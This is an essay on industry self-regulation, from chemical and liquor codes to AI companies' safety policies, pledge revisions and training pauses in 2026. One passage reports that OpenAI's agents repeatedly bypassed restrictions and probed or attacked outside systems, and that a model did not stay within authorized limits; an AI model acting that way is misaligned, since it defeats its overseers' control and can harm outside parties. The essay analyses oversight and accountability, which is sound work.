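A code without penalties can attract the firms that most need its good reputation. Suppose there are 5 clean chemical firms and 15 dirty ones, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Each firm that joins a code loses 1 point to fees and paperwork, but its reputation improves by 4 points multiplied by the share of members that are clean. If only the clean firms join, each gains 4 − 1 = 3 points. The first dirty firm to join gains about 2.3 points without cleaning up. Once all 15 have joined, only a quarter of the members are clean, so the 1-point improvement in reputation only offsets the fees and paperwork, and no firm gains from membership.

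Economists call this adverse selection. It differs from moral hazard, in which a firm makes less effort after joining because membership shields it from criticism. King and Lenox found results consistent with both, but no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or clean ones leaving after 1990, so the membership did not keep getting worse as it does in the example.

Inspections would stop the dirty firms in the example from joining the code without cleaning up. If cleaning up cost a dirty firm another 6 points, membership would cost it 7 points in total and give it a reputation worth at most 4, so it would stay out. The code would regain its value to the clean firms, but the dirty firms would pollute as much as before. They would clean up only if membership were worth more than 7 points, as it may have been for the cycling teams that had to join the MPCC to be invited to the Tour de France.

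Trade associations have trouble providing either the inspections or the rewards. American competition law limits how far companies can jointly punish a fellow member. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) also identifies free riding as a problem, because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

Later research partly supports this account. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' codes and found that a credible threat of expulsion helped a code attract cleaner firms. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the kinds of firm that chose to join Responsible Care, and estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But in a companion study they found that members had fewer accidents. A company has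 more reason to follow advice about accidents because an explosion can destroy its own plant, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on its neighbours.

The industry also changed the programme. In its reply to the research, quoted in Duke Chronicle (2002), it said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The 2013 studies used data mostly from before these changes, so they cannot show how well the outside checks worked.

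### Liquor on television

American distillers kept a costly promise for sixty years with no inspectors to enforce it. They stopped advertising on radio in 1936 and applied the same rule to television in 1948. Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, had ended only in 1933, and the distillers were on "shaky political ground", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*. Brewers and winemakers made no such promise, and in 1995 the beer industry spent $626 million on television advertising.

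By then the distillers were losing customers. According to the policy journal Regulation (1998), their American sales had fallen by about a third since 1979, and their share of the alcohol market had dropped from 44 per cent in 1970 to 29 per cent in 1995. Industry analysts also blamed healthier habits and stricter drink-driving laws, so it is unclear how much of the decline the advertising ban caused.

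In autumn 1995 Seagram, one of the world's largest distillers, planned its exit from its trade association's ban on broadcast advertising in a 27-page memorandum. Its executives decided to start with a few advertisements on local stations and cable channels, without announcing that they would break the ban. The first, for Crown Royal whisky, appeared on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June 1996. Two more companies soon moved towards broadcasting advertisements. On 7 November the association voted unanimously to drop the ban.

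The association voted quickly because it had little reason to defend the rule. The companies on its policy board sold about 90 per cent of the spirits in the country. If Seagram alone advertised, it would take customers from them, and they had no way to penalize it. The voluntary ban had also become much less useful for preventing government restrictions. In May 1996 the Supreme Court had struck down a state ban on advertising liquor prices, which made it less likely that a government could ban liquor commercials. President Bill Clinton and the head of the Federal Communications Commission condemned the change, but the commission later split two to two on whether to open an inquiry.

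According to the Roanoke Times' *Liquor Makers Repeal Ad Ban* (1996), the distillers' president said they repealed their ad ban because it put them at a disadvantage against beer and wine and encouraged people to think of spirits as somehow worse.

For several years the collapse of the rule had less effect than critics had feared, because the television networks still refused liquor advertisements. The networks had a financial reason to be cautious, since a public fight over liquor could lead to restrictions on beer commercials too. *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (Evans and Kelly, 1999), a report for the Federal Trade Commission, found that all six broadcast networks still banned advertisements for spirits while accepting those for beer and wine. NBC agreed to run liquor advertisements in December 2001 but soon reversed itself after protests, the Reporters Committee for Freedom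 of the Press reported.

The networks' refusal had delayed the advertising, but it could not stop distillers from going to cable channels that wanted the revenue. In *Still Growing After All These Years* (2006), the Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth counted 1,973 spirits advertisements on cable in 2001 and 46,854 in 2005.

### Breaches that others could see

Seagram broke the distillers' rule publicly, on television. The rule still collapsed, because the companies with the most reason to object to the breach also had the most to gain by copying it. A visible breach can even speed up a collapse. If a chemical company quietly neglects a code, its rivals may not find out and may go on complying, but the other distillers could see that Seagram was now reaching customers they were not.

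Visibility helped the biologists because their colleagues could act on a breach. A scientist who published a forbidden experiment would have revealed it to the people who reviewed papers and grant applications and shared materials. CVS customers could see from the empty tobacco shelves that the company had kept its word, but smokers who disliked the decision could punish CVS as easily as non-smokers could reward it.

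The distillers' remaining rules were much harder to check, because viewers who saw an advertisement could not tell who else was watching. The code barred distillers from aiming advertisements at people under 21, which they took to mean that more than half the audience had to be old enough to drink. Evans and Kelly found mixed compliance among eight large alcohol companies, including brewers. One company kept advertising on a programme for months after the available figures showed that most of the programme's audience was under age. Evans and Kelly recommended independent review of complaints, which none of the industry's codes provided.

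Outsiders could check chemical companies' emissions only because a law forced the companies to report them. King and Lenox observe that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. They argue that voluntary codes may need "informed outsiders", who can find out what members are doing and have no interest in protecting them.

The American nuclear power industry came closer to this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit members' plants. They can see problems that the public cannot, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act on what they find. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

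## What has happened to AI companies' own safety rules?

When AI companies began writing safety rules for their most capable models in 2023, each company set its own limits, tested its own models and judged its own compliance. They had no equivalent of the nuclear industry's inspectors.

### How the policies spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, which laboratories use when handling dangerous germs. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

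A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The signatories promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies signed later, and by March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a policy.

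The companies' policies had similar headings, but the companies promised different things. OpenAI's first framework allowed it to release only models whose remaining risk it rated medium or lower. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it might put a model on hold if its safeguards were inadequate, but it did not commit to doing so. Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing a model if the risk was critical, but it counted a danger only if the model would "uniquely enable" it. These differences remained after the Seoul promise because each company chose its own limits.

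A company could also publish a policy and then be slow to act on it. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published the model's safety information. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

### The White House commitments

An earlier set of promises shows more clearly how much companies' behaviour varied after signing the same text. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

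Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) divided the eight commitments into more specific criteria and gave each of the 16 companies a percentage score based on public evidence that it had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and the lowest score was 13.3 per cent. The average was a little over 50 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

These scores reflect only what companies disclosed. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as one that leaves them unprotected. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders could check than of how often companies broke their commitments. Still, counting signatures alone would not have revealed a gap of 70 percentage points.

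### Exceptions for careless rivals

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, it extended the exception to a situation much closer to ordinary competition. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger.

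Google DeepMind and OpenAI also added exceptions to their safety rules. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards lose much of their value unless every relevant developer applies them, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

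| Policy | What might lead to weaker safeguards | What the company promised to do first, or in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An actor whose recklessness is about to cause a global catastrophe | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival at or near a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to regulate |
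| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers not adopting similar protections | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival |

These clauses made parts of each policy conditional. OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding, since the rival must have released its system and OpenAI must still be more protective than the rival. But the second condition is easier to meet when the rival's safeguards are weaker, and if the rival has none, even weak safeguards would meet it.

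Google DeepMind's reasoning is sound for some dangers. If five companies have models that can help terrorists build a weapon and four of the companies block such requests, terrorists can use the fifth company's model. This is Schelling's whaling case, in which outsiders can undo all the good that the coalition's restraint does.

### Anthropic's first revisions

Anthropic also made its policy easier to keep in ways unrelated to its rivals. After the first year, it reported four small failures to follow the policy to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic had also replaced some of the specified tasks in one evaluation, and had not designed the tests in another area to provide the required safety margin. It judged that none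 of these failures had created much risk. It then removed or relaxed several of the requirements it had missed, including the fixed safety margin, which it thought nobody could yet calculate with confidence.

Two changes in 2025 attracted less attention. In March Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the list of thieves that its third level of security had to stop. The list now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas before it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic put that level into effect eight days later.

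Anthropic justified the May change by arguing that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, and will find it hard to persuade outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

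Despite these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic gave up that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divided the old policy into plans that the company expected to carry out whatever its rivals did, and recommendations for the whole industry. The company said about the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

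The difference is small for the less dangerous models. For models that can help someone with a basic scientific education make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep its existing safeguards, which it expects to meet its recommendation for the industry.

It is much larger for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its own staff, including its chief executive, could not misuse the system, and that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic thinks this would probably require about the fourth of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A company at that level should be able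 to stop most attacks by the best-equipped foreign intelligence services.

Anthropic itself promises only to work towards this. It will fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test its models for dangerous goals, and get better at finding jailbreaks. The plan does not require Anthropic to stop if these measures are not enough.

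The new version also added two kinds of publication. Anthropic sets itself public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it describes these as different from hard commitments. It must also publish Risk Reports every three to six months that explain the dangers of its models and why it believes the benefits justify them. If a report covers a model that has passed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside organization must review the full text and publish its opinion.

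Anthropic has met some of its new goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out in February 2026 to build, by January 2027, a system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It announced in October 2026 that it had succeeded. Because Anthropic chose the goal, was moderately confident of reaching it, and judged the result itself, the success is useful evidence of effort but weak evidence that the company would accept a goal it might fail.

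### What remains if rivals are careless

An appendix to version 3.0 contains Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay development, one for when it is clearly ahead and one for when every close competitor has contained the risk. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development.

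None of these promises covers the most difficult case, in which a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic would then be free to continue, even though a unilateral promise to stop would have mattered most in that case.

In April 2026, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 of its safety policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment even outside the situations listed in the appendix. It called this addition a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. Outsiders could not prove that Anthropic had broken this statement of intention, because a company can consider a pause and decide against it.

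### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, those others determine how fast AI develops, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. Kaplan made the same point to *Time*.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the revision and was speaking for himself, added that a commitment to halt work can make it harder for staff to be honest about test results. Suppose tests leave a 40 per cent chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means halting work and losing the lead, the staff who interpret the results will be under pressure to conclude that the model has not crossed it. They can more easily admit that it might have if the company must instead publish an analysis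 and take further precautions.

Anthropic's statements suggest this was a real problem. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

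However, the same facts can support a stricter rule. A company that finds it increasingly hard to show that a model is below a threshold could treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic could also have given the decision to outsiders who would lose nothing from a delay. The pressure Karnofsky describes comes as much from letting the company judge itself as from the promise to stop.

### Was it a broken promise?

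Anthropic had always formally been able to revise its safety policy with its board's approval, and Karnofsky points out that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably.

The timing weakens this defence. The exception in version 2.2 applied when a rival had reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the danger of stopping while careless developers continued, but wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected the situation to arise. A promise to stop has little value to rivals, governments or employees if the company withdraws it when keeping it begins to look like a disadvantage.

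Critics were still bringing up the change in autumn 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode listed it among actions he thought inconsistent with Anthropic's stated values (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Calvin also objected that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework alongside its main policy, one with no binding rules for models it uses internally. If a law requires the company to follow only the weaker document, the stronger one remains voluntary.

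Amodei replied by listing costly choices Anthropic had made. It had delayed its Mythos model, filtered biological questions aggressively, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the American military. thezvi agrees that these choices were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act. The choices show that the company sometimes accepts a loss for safety, but they do not replace the old promise, because rivals and regulators cannot use them to predict what Anthropic will do next.

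Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a commitment it will not follow. They also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that the change was evidence that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology.

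### Judging risk against rivals

Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to justify a model partly by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the danger other companies' models already create. The argument is reasonable for a single decision, because if a dangerous capability is already freely available, another company that offers it may do little additional harm.

GovAI, the research centre that published Williams and Freund's analysis, has warned that judging risk relative to rivals can raise the total risk. Suppose ten companies each have a model with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 4.9 per cent, and it would still be 4.4 per cent if one company withdrew its model. Each of the ten can therefore argue that its own contribution is small, and none of them acts.

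A safety standard set relative to competitors' models can also loosen substantially through small steps. Suppose two rivals each consider it acceptable to release a model 10 per cent riskier than the other's latest. If they take turns releasing models and use the full allowance each time, the tenth release will be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started from.

Anthropic tried to limit this. If it relies on marginal risk when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also admit when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no Anthropic shares and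 help choose the company's directors, must approve the report.

These requirements make the reasoning visible, which should help critics catch a bad argument, but they do not set a level of total risk at which the argument stops being acceptable. Anthropic must also judge safeguards at companies it cannot inspect, and it has a commercial reason to underrate those safeguards.

### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

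Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and some changes made it stricter. From April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the Trust had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. From July, Anthropic had to disclose every redaction in the public version. But it also stopped guaranteeing the complete report to all ordinary staff and instead promised it to at least 200 employees, saying that some of the information was too sensitive to share across such a large company.

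The changes to the thresholds are harder to classify. In February the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" a capable group cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. From May the model had to be capable of replacing one of the world's few leading specialists, but the catastrophe needed only to be comparable to COVID-19. A model that greatly helps experts without replacing a specialist might have crossed only the old threshold, while one that could replace a specialist in designing a somewhat less deadly weapon might cross only the new one.

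Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI research twice. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as in the best sustained period without such help, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the difference.

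The doubling applies to the rate of progress, which does not necessarily double when researchers get twice as much done. If developers would normally improve their models' effective scale ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two ninefold improvements in that year, or 81-fold.

The second comparison can make a large difference. Suppose other sources of progress decline, so that the field would move at half its old speed without AI, and AI tools restore the old speed. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but progress is no faster than before, so the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not a sign of it. The comparison fits that purpose, but it also means that AI could do much of the company's research without triggering the additional measures.

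### Crossing the research threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged that the acceleration was still less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the example above, that would be a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with the 81-fold needed to cross the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by July.

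thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's broader study of Anthropic estimated progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range was too wide to settle by measurement alone whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as its official view, thought the evidence showed that it already had.

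On 10 November 2026, shortly before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Eight days earlier, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

This somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic admitted to crossing a threshold when it could have kept disputing that it had, and the admission came after crossing had become less burdensome. But METR had just published its doubts, and companies that mislead investors can be sued, so Anthropic had other reasons to be candid.

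The admission also shows how much the policy had changed. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves, and Anthropic had promised not to continue without the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must carry out its own plans and report on them, but it would have to delay only in the two situations in the appendix. Amodei describes the leading American developers as often only a few months apart, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that nobody else will soon reach the same point. It also seems unlikely to have strong evidence that every rival has contained the risk.

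Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, had promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also defended the decision to redact much of METR's study, because the details could help other developers speed up. That is a good reason to keep them secret, but it leaves the public unable to check the forecasts the decision depended on. At the end of November, Amodei announced a 14-day wait, which the RSP had not required, before new frontier models could help improve their successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

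### Google's pledge on weapons

Some companies have also made rules about what their customers may do with AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the American military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

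The military continued the project, and other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, so leakage was high. Google's pledge lasted almost seven years, but during that time military customers became more attractive and Google's rivals became more willing to serve them. OpenAI, for example, removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024.

Google removed its list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. The change replaced a rule that outsiders could easily apply with principles that require judgment in every case. In 2018 an employee could have called a weapons contract a breach, but after the change she would have to show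 that it violated international law or lacked proper oversight.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic kept two restrictions on military use of its AI in 2026, even though this hurt the company considerably. It had signed a contract with the Department of Defense in 2025 worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic allowed most military work but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons.

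The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, but did not accept that a supplier should decide how Claude was used. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use emergency powers to make it cooperate. Amodei refused, pointing out that the threats implied Claude was both a danger and essential.

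On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to replace them. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, a measure meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The lost contract was small for a company that earned billions of dollars a year. The designation was far more dangerous because it could drive away other customers who did business with the military.

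OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same evening. It said it had the same objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the words "all lawful purposes". It relied on existing laws and military rules, technical safeguards it would control, and the involvement of its own engineers. After critics complained that some surveillance of Americans might be lawful, OpenAI added more explicit language about it within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the original deal had looked opportunistic.

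The two companies' terms differed in who would decide a disputed case. A prohibited use would break Anthropic's contract even if government lawyers considered it legal, while OpenAI's original terms depended much more on what the law allowed and how the government interpreted it. Anthropic's rule spread in part, because OpenAI took over the work but felt obliged to adopt some version of the restrictions and then to strengthen them.

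Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company illegally for speaking out. The government had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company had to challenge that designation in a different court. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation, so it stayed in force while the court considered the case.

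The break with the Pentagon also won Anthropic some public support. Within a day, Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

In the same week, Anthropic abandoned one unilateral norm, its promise to stop development, and kept another, its restrictions on military use, despite serious consequences. The restrictions were easier to defend because they had some effect even when rivals refused to adopt them. Anthropic could refuse to supply its model for autonomous weapons and still develop better models. Stopping development would have made it fall behind its competitors and, by its own reasoning, would not have made anyone safer if careless rivals continued.

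## Should an AI company pause if its rivals will not?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, but later that year both it and OpenAI paused or delayed part of their work without any agreement that rivals would do the same. How much they gave up varied widely, because a company can hold back a release, a stage of training or one use of a model and carry on with everything else.

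### Holding back finished models

Anthropic first held back a model in 2022, before it had a safety policy. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, around the time Google opened its Bard chatbot and the Chinese company Baidu introduced Ernie Bot. Meta had recently given researchers its Llama model, and xAI was just starting.

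Nobody can say how much Anthropic lost through this first delay. Without it, the company might have launched the first popular chatbot, or one that few people noticed. Most outsiders did not know about the decision at the time, so they could not check it or follow the example.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model much more publicly. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected organizations first so they could repair their software. The company gave up sales to everyone else but kept using Mythos itself and developing new models. Other customers could see that they could not buy it, and the organizations with access could judge whether it was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed.

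Competitors, including Meta, which launched Muse Spark that month, kept releasing models. But a competitor could undo the benefit of Anthropic's restraint only by releasing a model about as good at breaking into computers. Until that happened, defenders had more time each week. Anthropic was using its lead to reduce the danger, whereas a company that stops training loses some of its lead.

### OpenAI's training pauses

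In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives, on its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered training meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI slowed other development and paused work on its Astra model.

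In late September OpenAI said it would stop training its most capable models, and stop testing or running them with tools, until it was confident it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

OpenAI made these decisions after its agents had repeatedly bypassed its restrictions and in some cases attacked or probed outside systems. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would give up before anything had gone wrong.

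OpenAI continued to launch products. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses. By 19 November it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *AI #195*. That release came within two months of the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1.

Outsiders mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own statement that training had stopped. The company did not sign agreements with its first embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside it, until 16 November.

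Other developers kept releasing models. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, xAI released Grok 4.6, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, at first with restricted access. But some of OpenAI's rivals also held back. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Both companies had problems of their own, so OpenAI's example may not have influenced either decision.

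### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work was not good enough by January.

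The delay stopped only pretraining. Anthropic could still improve its existing models, including the recently released Claude Fable 5.2. Its rivals were also releasing models. Besides OpenAI's new ones, Google released Hydrogen and Neon that month, and the Chinese Qwen series added Qwen4 Max.

Amodei measured the six-week delay partly against the American lead over Chinese models, which he put at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 per cent of that. If Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, as METR estimated, a six-week delay would also forgo as much progress as the company used to make in about twelve weeks.

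These figures overstate the loss if Anthropic's researchers keep finding better training methods during the delay, because a run that starts in January can use everything they learned in November and December. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Many things can move the share price of a company that has been public for less than two weeks, but such a rise would be unlikely if investors thought the delay would do serious damage.

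The 14-day wait that Amodei announced the same day is an experiment, and it probably sets Anthropic back much less. While a new frontier model is on hold, the company can keep using older models to develop the new model's successor. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster than the previous one does, a two-week wait loses less than three days of progress. The loss will grow if each new model speeds up research by more than the last, which is also when a speed limit would matter most.

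### Could anyone check the delay?

StanislavKrym posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A commenter asked whether there was any way to know that the announcement was not safety-washing, or making a company look safer than it is. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training.

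Public information could not show whether the pause delayed pretraining. Anthropic had not published a schedule with a November start, and it decided for itself how long to wait and what would count as good enough to resume. A company in that position can announce a delay and then start on the date it had always planned.

Another commenter replied that a false announcement would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it. This argument is reasonable for a company that moved more than 100 people to safety projects, since many of them would know whether their work had changed. Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them. But these deterrents work better against an outright lie than against exaggeration. For example, employees may disagree about whether a run that was likely to slip by three weeks anyway has been delayed by three weeks or six.

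A third commenter pointed out that Anthropic had moved staff from improving models to making them safer, which is a sacrifice even if the date means little. To check, outsiders would need the earlier plan, records of how Anthropic used its chips, and access to the people who made the decision. Evaluators inside the company might get all three.

OpenAI has suggested a cruder measure that outsiders could follow, the perplexity of its base models over time. It published these figures and proposed them as an aid to pacing development, as Zvi explains in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. If every company published dated figures, a long pause in pretraining might show up as a flat stretch. But a six-week pause could easily go unnoticed between two releases, and the companies would be reporting their own numbers.

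### Who gets the lead?

Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that powerful AI could not be built safely.

The usual argument against a lone pause is that a careful company would lose its lead to less careful rivals. Having a careful company in the lead makes a catastrophe less likely, so on this view the company should continue.

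In June 2026, Anthropic asked governments and AI companies to create a way of slowing down together. Its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). They added that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

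A pause will reduce a company's lead, but how much depends on what the company stops. Anthropic kept its technical advantage when it restricted access to Mythos. A two-week wait before using a new model in research might set a company back a few days. If a company stopped all work on more capable models for a year, its rivals would very likely overtake it.

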